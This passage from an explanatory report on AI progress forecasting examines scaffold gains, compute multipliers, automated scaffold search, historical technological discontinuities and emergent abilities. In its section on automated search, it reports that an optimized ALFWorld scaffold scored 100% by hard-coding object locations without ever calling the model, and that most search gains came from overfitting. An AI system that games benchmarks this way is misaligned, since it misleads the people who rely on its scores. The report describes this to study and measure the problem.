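Lifland and colleagues then had to combine the gains from different enhancements. If two enhancements worked independently, their gains would multiply. If one did everything the other did, adding the weaker one would change nothing. They chose values in between by raising the weaker gain to a power between 0 and 1. To combine Toolformer's gain of 7 with a gain of 9 from earlier tools, they guessed a power of 0.3 because the tools overlapped, and got 9 × 7^0.3, or about 16.

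To combine the five kinds of enhancement, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and gave each a smaller exponent than the one before:

total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M at 0.6, partly by judgment. By late 2023 their totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Putting these into the formula shows how much depends on M:

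| M | Total gain by late 2023 | Growth per year in SaferAI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 4 times |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 46,000 | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 40 times |

Lifland and colleagues considered all four values of M defensible. With full multiplication (M = 1), the total would be about 860 million, which is implausible.

They had almost no evidence for choosing among these values. The best came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. By their reading of the published results, ReAct added 9 points to GPT-3.5's score, LATS added 39, and the two together added 49, almost exactly the sum. They had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, these gains are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 4, 400 and 1,850, so the combined factor is close to the product of the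 other two. But this is one pair of enhancements on one benchmark, and the 15-point estimate comes from just two models.

Researchers can measure what two enhancements contribute, and how well they combine, by running the same model with neither, with each alone and with both. Comparing finished scaffolds is less informative. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studied scaffolds that other models had built for GPT-5.4 mini, and compared runs that used each technique with runs that didn't. The gains were large, but the techniques often occurred together, so the comparison can't show what each one contributes or how well they combine.

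Even a good value for M would leave other problems. The newer enhancements tended to use more computing power per task, so part of the trend comes from higher spending. Enhancements can also probably improve any one model only so far. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to enhance GPT-2, a small model from 2019, until it matched GPT-4 at competitive programming. They tentatively recommend tracking raw performance instead of compute-equivalent gain, especially over long periods. That seems right, since a trend in the multiplier could steepen just because training compute had stopped helping on the chosen benchmarks.

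### When one multiplier is enough

A single multiplier describes a scaffold well if the scaffold matches the same proportional increase in training compute at every level of performance. Otherwise, the multiplier depends on the performance level at which it is measured. Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 50% in a scaffold, and that ten times the training compute adds 10 points without the scaffold and 15 points with it. Reaching 50% without the scaffold would take 10 times the training compute. But a developer who kept the scaffold and accepted the original 40% could cut training compute only by a factor of 10^(10/15), or about 4.6. Davidson and colleagues note that both are valid ways to define the gain.

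Differences between models are a more serious obstacle. If a scaffold cuts one model's cost of reaching a given score tenfold and raises another's tenfold, the geometric average of the two cost ratios is 1, and the scaffold wrongly appears to have no effect. An average over models is useful only when the scaffold affects them all similarly, as on ScienceAgentBench, where Gundlach and colleagues found that the specialist scaffold made models consistently cheaper and more accurate.

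The same difficulty arises with training compute. In the Center for AI Safety's results on SWE-bench Pro, switching GPT-5.4 nano to Codex raised its score about as much as replacing it with the full GPT-5.4. Anyone who knew the training compute of both models could convert that gain into a rough compute multiplier. The full model gained much less from the switch, and expressing its gain as compute would require a larger model from the same family. The most capable model at a given time usually has no larger model to compare it with, so its multiplier has to come from extrapolating a curve.

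A strong model may also gain nothing measurable from a scaffold. Gai and colleagues put their branching scaffold around QED-Nano, a small model trained intensively to write proofs for Olympiad problems. No version of the scaffold that used seven or fewer calls clearly improved the results, though a much larger version did. A multiplier measured on an ordinary model of that size would have predicted QED-Nano's gain poorly.

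A multiplier is therefore usable when it compares two named scaffolds for one model, on one kind of task and at a stated budget, as long as the score still rises with training compute or spending. It can then help a developer decide whether to pay for a better scaffold or a larger model. A multiplier for scaffolding in general can't help with that decision, because the gain could be tenfold for one model and negative for another.

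## Do scaffold gains last when better models arrive?

A developer who pays for a better scaffold today may not need it with next year's model. One way to check is to run successive models in both an elaborate scaffold and a plain one, and record the gap between each model's two scores.

The gain from a scaffold shrinks if newer models can do more of its work themselves, and grows if stronger models make better use of it. Scaffolds may also improve independently of models. The score gap between any two scaffolds would then be about the same for every model, but a single unchanged model would keep scoring higher in newer scaffolds.

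Better models may make some parts of a scaffold unnecessary and others more useful. A shrinking gap between scaffolds' scores can also be misleading, because once a plain scaffold solves 95% of a benchmark, no other scaffold can add more than 5 percentage points, however much it might add on harder work.

### What models have absorbed

The clearest case is step-by-step reasoning. In 2022, people got better answers by prompting a model to work through a problem in stages. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) to reason at length before answering. Other developers soon did the same, and users no longer had to prompt for it. A model trained to reason still writes a lot of text, so the extra computing cost of step-by-step prompting remains.

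Coding scaffolds have become simpler too. Mini-SWE-agent is the plain scaffold behind SWE-bench's "bash only" list. *How mini‑SWE‑agent Solves 65% of SWE‑bench Bugs*, by Data Party THU, reports that in 2025 an early version had about 100 lines of core code and solved about 65% of the benchmark's problems. By September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, according to the leaderboard run by the evaluation company Vals AI.

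On the same benchmark, the right scaffold could add almost 30 points to the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but no scaffold could add more than 3 points to the score Opus 5 gets with mini-SWE-agent.

Part of this apparent absorption comes from the benchmark's ceiling. Models may also have learned some of the fixes in training. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered it likely that training data already included SWE-bench.

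Scaffolds still mattered on harder tasks in early 2026. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 81.8% in the ForgeCode scaffold. Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce the ForgeCode score from its public code, but the next-best hand-built scaffold reached 75.3%.

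As models improve, developers tend to notice scaffold features becoming unnecessary one at a time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would finish tasks too early when its context window was nearly full, so Anthropic's engineers added context resets to the scaffold. When they used the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer finished early, and the resets were unnecessary.

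Removing such features doesn't necessarily leave scaffolds with less to do. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026) quotes Anthropic's argument, from a March 2026 post, that the space of interesting scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve. Instead, it moves." Stronger models can attempt longer tasks, which create new work for a scaffold.

A model can also absorb only part of a scaffold's gain. In the competition-math experiment by Gai, Block and Risteski, training a model of the same size on the scaffold's records recovered less than half of the gain.

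### Do stronger models gain less from scaffolds?

Before running his GAIA experiment, Starace predicted that the three flagship models would show smaller gaps between their best and worst scaffolds than the mid-tier models. On the easier questions, Anthropic's models fitted the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

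The results of a statistical model covering both levels contradicted the prediction. Opus gained more from the two planning scaffolds than most of the other models did. The harder questions influence this result most because there are more of them and the gaps are larger.

However, the evidence against Starace's prediction is weaker than the gaps above suggest, because they leave out the runs lost to the web-page error. If those runs are counted as failures, Haiku has the largest gap of any model on the harder questions, at 20 points against 14 for Opus. ReAct also had different tools from the two planning scaffolds. When only the planning scaffolds are compared, Haiku, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold on the harder questions, which is closer to what Starace predicted.

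He also switched off the models' reasoning mode to control costs, although he had planned to leave it on. This removed a skill the models had already learned, and a scaffold that prompts them to write a plan may have partly restored it. The experiment shows that a strong model can still gain a lot from a better scaffold, but it doesn't show that strong models generally gain more.

Results from Terminal-Bench are just as mixed. In scores listed by Lee and colleagues, moving from Terminus-2 to Terminus-KIRA, another hand-built scaffold, added 11.8 points for Opus 4.6 and only 5.4 for the weaker Haiku 4.5, as complementarity predicts. But in *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), which used a corrected version of the benchmark, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3.4 points lower in Terminus-KIRA than in Terminus-2. The gap is three tasks and may be due to chance, but Terminus-KIRA showed no sign of its earlier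 advantage. Luna comes from a different company than Opus and Haiku, so this need not mean that later models absorbed the gain.

Studies of automated scaffold design offer some further support for complementarity. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that scaffolds for less capable models are harder to optimize. In *CHART* (2026), the same search procedure ended with higher scores for models with more training. But a model with more training would probably score higher in most scaffolds, so a higher final score doesn't show that it gained more from the search.

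### Training a model in its own scaffold

The case for complementarity is stronger when one company develops both the model and the scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude by reinforcement learning inside Claude Code. It can also adapt Claude Code to features of Claude that outsiders cannot inspect. The model and scaffold could then become better suited to each other, and a competitor that only builds scaffolds couldn't copy the result without paying to train a model.

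Gundlach and colleagues present this as speculation. Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, and some models did worse in another scaffold, SWE-agent, than in a generalist one, but neither result shows that joint training was the cause. They also consider that future models might design whatever tools they need and make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, but they think it more likely that scaffolds will remain important or become more so.

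Researchers have begun to test joint training. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model both to edit its scaffold and to solve tasks. Its 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well on text classification as Meta-Harness, which uses a separate, more powerful model to write the scaffold. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between searching for a better scaffold and training the model. Training changes which mistakes the model makes, so the scaffold that works best for a frozen model may not work best for the same model after more training.

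Absorption and complementarity can happen together, because a model trained in one scaffold may learn to do part of that scaffold's work while becoming more dependent on the rest.

### One model in 35 scaffold releases

If scaffolds improve independently of models, an unchanged model should do better as its scaffold develops. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* using Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source scaffold for programming. They ran the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, in 35 releases of the scaffold, from version 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, which came out over about half a year. They hosted the model on their own server so that no one could update it during the study.

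Each release attempted the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified twice, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt, making 3,500 attempts in total. The sample roughly matched the benchmark's mix of difficulty, with 20 problems that an engineer would be expected to fix within 15 minutes, 25 that would take up to an hour and five up to four hours.

The success rate varied across releases without a clear trend, averaging 30.5% and ranging from 23% to 39%. One of the earliest releases had the highest rate. The correlation between release order and success rate was 0.21, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

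However, token use rose by 71%, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had grown by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns. These increases compound because the scaffold sends the whole history to the model on every turn.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the ups and downs in the success rate came from real changes in the scaffold, because repeated attempts at a problem had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. This still leaves considerable room for chance. If two attempts disagree 12.3% of the time, the average variance of a single attempt is half of that, and each release's rate is an average over 100 attempts:

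standard deviation due to chance = √(0.123 ÷ 2 ÷ 100) ≈ 2.5 percentage points

If all 35 releases were equally good, their scores would still typically span about 10 points by chance. The actual range was 16 points, so the releases probably did differ, but by less than that range suggests. With this much random variation, the study could easily have missed a gradual improvement of three or four points.

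The design may have hidden progress in other ways. Later releases take more turns, so the ten-minute limit may have hurt them more. Some updates, such as support for other interface languages, had little to do with fixing bugs. Alibaba's developers may also have been adapting Qwen Code to newer Qwen models, but the study used the same model throughout, so it would have missed any gains that appear only with newer ones.

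Releases with a larger share of new features tended to solve more problems but used more tokens. Releases that were mostly fixes also used more tokens but didn't solve more problems. Large changes to the code that communicates with the model carried a particular risk of lowering success rates.

Qwen Code has more than 300 automated tests, but none measures how many tasks the agent solves or how many tokens it uses. Developers could therefore make the agent worse without noticing. Several scaffolds in the study had ten or more releases a week, including previews, so an evaluator who wants a fixed-scaffold series needs to fix the version as well as the name.

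### When models write the scaffolds

Automated scaffold design includes the measurement that Qwen Code's developers lacked. A model proposes a change to a scaffold, a program tests the new version on a set of tasks, and the model uses the results to propose the next change.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code. Zhang and colleagues started with a simple agent that had a shell and a file editor, and ran 80 rounds using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The program kept an archive of working versions and sometimes developed the weaker ones further, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% for the first agent to 50% for the best one, which had more precise editing tools, made several attempts at each problem and used another model to choose among them.

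Meta-Harness instead uses one model to write scaffolds for another. Its coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, can read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier attempt. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds. *AutoSaddler* (2026) also uses records of agents at work to optimize scaffolds, and tests the result on GAIA2, a successor to GAIA.

All three studies tried their finished scaffolds with models that the search had not used:

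| Study and task | Model used in the search | Model used in the test | Original scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, olympiad math | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 nano | 23.0% | 31.7% |
| | | GPT-5.4 mini | 28.8% | 30.4% |
| *AutoSaddler*, GAIA2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 35.6% |

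Scaffold gains can carry over to other models, but their size varies greatly. In the GAIA2 test, a scaffold from Meta-Harness raised Haiku's score by only 0.2 points. In the math test, the new scaffold let models look up solved problems. Across five models, scores averaged 4.7 points higher than with no lookup, but only 1.3 points higher than with an ordinary keyword search.

Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a direct successor to the model used in the search, so it offers the best test of whether a gain lasts. It improved by 40.5 points, but much of that gain may have come from fixing a mismatch with the original scaffold rather than from strong complementarity. In the original scaffold, it scored a point below its predecessor, which suggests that the scaffold didn't suit it.

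A scaffold also has to work on new tasks. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench raised the score on Polyglot, a multi-language programming benchmark, from 14.2% to 28.9%. By contrast, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) optimized a scaffold on three tasks that involved improving computer systems and found that it helped a new model with similar tasks but gave no clear gain on unrelated ones.

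### How much of the gain is real?

Search can also find ways to raise a score that have little to do with better design. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide each gain into three parts:

total gain = overfitting + extra computing + remainder

Researchers can estimate overfitting by switching off shortcuts that exploit patterns in the benchmark and measuring how far the score falls. They can estimate the effect of extra computing by giving the original scaffold the same computing budget as the new one, such as by allowing it several attempts. The gain left after subtracting both effects is an upper limit on the improvement that might carry over to other tasks, because some shortcuts may have gone undetected.

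In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, leaving at most 32% for other causes. The most extreme example came from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The search produced a 503-line scaffold for a very small model, and the scaffold scored 100% on the tasks used in the search. It contained a list of the places where objects are usually found and never called the model.

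Results were better on SWE-bench, where Meta-Harness raised the scores of four Qwen models by 8 to 33 points. Most of each gain remained after subtracting the effects of overfitting and extra compute. But on problems that Meta-Harness hadn't used in its search, two of the four models did worse with the new scaffold than with the original. A different search method found no gain on SWE-bench with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The lack of gain is consistent with absorption, but the change of method could also explain it.

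The budget also matters in a comparison by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, which ran three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The original scaffold averaged 68.2%, and a scaffold revised by automated search without access to the correct results averaged 67.4%. Giving the original scaffold five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised the average to 72.3%. Search was much more useful on ARC-AGI-3, which has long games with unfamiliar rules. Adapting the scaffold to each game scored 80% higher there than repeatedly refining the attempts in a fixed scaffold.

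*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2026) compares better scaffolds with larger models. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges from case descriptions, GPT-OSS-20B in an optimized scaffold beat the larger GPT-OSS-120B in a basic one by 16 points on a single attempt. When each had 64 attempts and needed to succeed only once, the larger model was ahead by 4 points. About 21 of the 25 points the small model gained from the scaffold came from cases it could already solve some of the time. Later models seem particularly likely to achieve this kind of gain without the scaffold, because they only need to do more reliably what earlier models could already do.

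Other scaffolds give a model information it would not otherwise have. Answering one HotpotQA question correctly required finding an article about a film producer. The basic scaffold repeated the original question as its second search and never found the article in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold searched for the person it had just identified, and the model answered correctly 122 times.

### Counting an absorbed gain twice

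Suppose a model scores 40% in a plain scaffold and 55% in an elaborate one. A year later, a new model scores 55% in both. A fixed-scaffold series using the plain scaffold shows a 15-point gain from better models, and the earlier comparison shows a 15-point gain from the elaborate scaffold. A forecaster who adds both gains to the original 40% gets 70%, although no system scores more than 55%. The sum counts the same 15 points twice, because the elaborate scaffold adds nothing to the new model's score.

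Adding the separate gains from a scaffold and a model can instead underestimate their combined effect when the two complement each other. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the new scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 20% to 50%. Replacing that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original scaffold lowered the score by 1 point. Adding both changes to the original 20% gives 49%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 59.5% in the new scaffold.

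A forecaster who tracks models and scaffolds separately therefore needs to measure the scaffold's gain again with each new model. In the first example, the forecaster would measure no gain and correctly keep the forecast at 55%.

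## When does a task measure jump although its parts improve smoothly?

Retesting a scaffold with each new model shows how well the system works now, but does not predict sudden changes. Performance on a task can jump even when everything that contributes to it improves steadily. The clearest examples come from older technologies, whose records are long enough to show what normal progress looked like.

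### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group, collected such examples to help judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict. Its size is the number of years by which the progress came early:

size = (new record − last record) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last record

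Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units represent 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a 95-year discontinuity. Because elapsed years are subtracted, catching up doesn't count. If nothing improves for a century and then all the expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

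AI Impacts ignores steps smaller than ten years and calls those of at least 100 years "large". It calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from the earlier trend. This label matters when the record is sparse or erratic, because a new point can land far from the best-fitting line without being surprising.

The past rate of progress also depends partly on judgment. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers decided at each point whether the trend so far looked linear or exponential and where the current trend began. After one jump they kept the old rate, but after two in a row they usually started a new, faster trend.

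### What the search found

The group examined 38 trends (37 by another of its counts) in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 20 of them robust. Ten events produced a robust discontinuity of more than a century:

| Event | Metric | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
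| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
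| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose trends, many of them suggested by members of the public, that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share isn't an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts describes its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

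*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 4.6 discontinuities per trend for "product features", compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. A product feature is a desirable quality, such as a ship's size, that is much narrower than the product's overall purpose. Both figures include less convincing jumps as well as robust ones.

The gap is probably less general than it looks. At least 37 of the 88 discontinuities come from two trends in the size of British warships and four in the height of structures. These trends overlap, and the Eiffel Tower, for example, counts as a jump in three of them. The 17 warship jumps also depend on the assumption that progress was linear or exponential. If the researchers instead fit a hyperbola, which accelerates faster than an exponential, all 17 disappear, and the Great Eastern's jump shrinks from 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

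Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect faster progress to follow, rather than a return to the old rate.

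### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events in the table are about crossing the Atlantic, and the 1919 flight shows why the measure of that task is so prone to jumps.

Passenger liners held the transatlantic speed record for about 80 years and raised it gradually, to around 26 knots by 1909. Ten years later, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at an average of 106 knots. The 351-year figure implies that ships had been gaining only about 0.22 knots a year.

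Aircraft had not suddenly become faster. AI Impacts also tracked the airspeed record from 1903 to 1976, and the only discontinuity of more than ten years came in 1956. The Wright brothers' first aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and speeds rose from there. But that aircraft could fly only a few hundred feet, and a nonstop crossing takes about 1,600 miles. Until range reached that figure, gains in airspeed had no effect on the Atlantic record:

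record speed = speed of the fastest ship, or of the fastest aircraft with a range of at least 1,600 miles, whichever is higher

Even if aircraft speed and range both grew smoothly, the speed record for crossing the ocean would still jump on the day that range reached 1,600 miles. The size of the jump depends on how much faster aircraft were than ships by then. If the Wright brothers' aircraft had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, Grace estimates that it would have been about six years ahead of the trend for ships, too little to count as a jump. Even that estimate favors the aircraft, because it compares its top speed with a ship's average over a whole voyage. In that case, the record would have risen faster as aircraft improved, without a jump.

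A few weeks before Alcock and Brown, another crew had flown across the Atlantic in stages. They took more than ten days, longer than a fast steamship needed in the 1850s.

This kind of jump therefore requires a new technology that improves faster than the established one on the quality being measured, and a minimum requirement on some other quality that keeps the new technology out of use until it is far ahead on the measured one. Suppose people pay $100 for a bookkeeping job and will accept an AI agent's work only if it is at least 99% accurate. The agent's cost falls from $20 to $5 to $1 while its accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. The lowest price of acceptable bookkeeping stays at $100 until the agent reaches 99%, then drops to $1.

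### A jump that could have been foreseen

The first intercontinental ballistic missile, the Soviet R-7, cut the minimum time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. A large jump was physically unavoidable because the missile's range depended on its speed.

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at speed v and an angle of 45 degrees travels a distance of

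R = v²/g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 1,600 miles, it has to leave at about 5 kilometers a second, which carries it forward at roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft crossing in the data before 1957 averaged 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the ocean at all would therefore beat the record about 24-fold.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* makes the same point in reverse. The R-7 missile probably flew at about 10,000 knots, though the researchers are unsure of the exact figure. To stay below a 100-year discontinuity, it would have had to fly slower than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometers.

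Grace argues that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted this jump. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds. A forecaster could have extended the trend in rocket speed to the point where it implied an intercontinental range, and so estimated when the record would jump and how far. A series that recorded only the fastest crossing would have contained no rockets until August 1957.

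Grace made this argument decades later, knowing that rockets were the new technology to watch. A forecaster in 1950 would have had to pick rockets from many candidates. The date also depends on someone paying for the attempt. After the first Atlantic telegraph cable failed in 1858, eight years passed before the second one worked, mostly for lack of support.

### Twenty steps in a row

Some tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 90% each, this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

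Now suppose an engineer adds a checker to the scaffold that catches nine out of ten errors, and the agent fixes every error the checker catches. The failure rate per step falls from 10% to 1%, and the chance of finishing the task rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%, with no change to the model.

| Steps in the task | Success without the checker | Success with the checker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 9 points |
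| 5 | 59% | 95% | 36 points |
| 20 | 12% | 82% | 70 points |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 37 points |
| 500 | practically 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |

The gain is largest for tasks of about 25 steps. On much shorter tasks the agent was already likely to succeed, and on much longer ones it still usually fails. The same checker could therefore look like a minor improvement on one benchmark and a major one on another.

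Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that an agent completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

If steps succeed or fail independently, a model that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps, and a model that gets 99% right has the same chance on a task of 69 steps. When errors are rare, this task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes it about ten times longer. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 simple steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. Under the same assumption, those lengths would correspond to error rates of 0.03% and 0.16% per step, a difference that a test of single steps would hardly detect.

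Multiplying probabilities makes a curve steep, but the curve stays continuous. If the checker's catch rate rose slowly from zero to 50% and then to 90%, success on the 20-step task would rise gradually to 36% and then to 82%. The jump comes from adding a good checker all at once, and the long chain of steps makes it bigger.

The 82% also depends on the agent fixing every error the checker catches. If the agent instead retries the step only once, with the same 90% chance of success, each step is 98.1% reliable and the whole task succeeds 68% of the time. If it retries until the checker accepts the result, the task succeeds 80% of the time. A checker that rejects correct work would take extra time and might exhaust the agent's budget.

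### When errors are correlated

A checker helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the model, which is likely when the same model does both jobs. Suppose the checker can't recognize half of the model's errors and catches 90% of the rest. The failure rate per step falls only to 5.5%, and the 20-step task succeeds 32% of the time instead of 82%.

Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. If the agent is perfect on half of the tasks and 80% reliable per step on the other half, its average reliability is still 90% per step. But it completes 51% of the tasks without a checker, including all of the easy half. Adding a checker that catches nine out of ten errors raises this to 83%. The final score is about the same as with independent errors, but the gain is 33 points instead of 70. Someone who knew only the average reliability per step would badly underestimate how well the agent worked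 without the checker.

Early mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best model in this comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69.

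To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat when the record was entirely correct, so length alone lowers accuracy. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. For the other models, a checker may help more than the simple formula predicts, because removing an error also makes later errors less likely.

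Recent systems still do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for working 3D worlds, including scenes in which each event must trigger the next. The performance of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps when the model ran alone, but declined more gradually in Claude Code. Of the four systems analyzed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex did best as sequences got longer. These results fit the idea that scaffolds matter more on longer tasks, though they don't show whether checking was the reason.

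### Jumps created by the scale

A score can rise sharply without any sharp change in the system. This possibility has been central to a dispute about "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Wei and colleagues argue that no one can predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because smaller models show no sign of them.

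The main challenge came in 2023 from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They start from the fact that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and a test gives credit only when all L tokens in the answer are correct, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

As with a chain of steps, the chance of getting a whole answer right is the product of the chances of getting each part right, if errors are independent. Suppose an answer has five digits, and three models of increasing size get each digit right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time. They get the whole answer right 0.2%, 8% and 59% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would most likely score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the larger models.

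Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted the number of wrong tokens instead of scoring each answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise.

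Researchers could also create apparent emergence through their choice of measure. Image-compressing networks improved steadily as they grew, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted only images reproduced with less than a chosen amount of error.

The formula assumes that tokens are right or wrong independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They also say that language models may have real emergent abilities. They give strong evidence that many reported jumps came from the scoring.

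A strict score, which gives no partial credit, may be the one that matters. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei's reply that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. An athlete's jumping height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post argues that many real tasks are similar because they require several things to go right in a row. It adds that no one may know how to divide such a task into predictable parts until someone has solved it.

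A jump in a functional metric is real if a near miss is of no use to anyone. An aircraft that runs out of fuel 100 miles short of Ireland has failed to cross the Atlantic, so the jump in 1919 was real. A translation with one awkward sentence is still useful, so a score that counts it as a failure exaggerates the improvement when the last mistakes disappear. A graded score is useful in both cases because it can show that a system is approaching the threshold.

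Some jumps also remain after researchers switch to a graded score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models' task performance with their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On four sets of exam questions and math problems, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. On the two exam sets, the same pattern appeared when they measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. The climb was gradual rather than a single step, but extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still have missed it.

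The evidence for true steps is better in very small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, each size trained ten times from different random starting points. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version and the next. The timing varied randomly from run to run, though larger models improved earlier on average.

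The researchers traced the jump to a few attention patterns, which determine what earlier text the model uses. Copying those patterns from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) similarly finds that models trained to add numbers fall into two separate groups, one good at addition and one bad, even on a continuous measure of error. Scoring alone can't explain either result, but neither shows that today's much larger models improve in steps.

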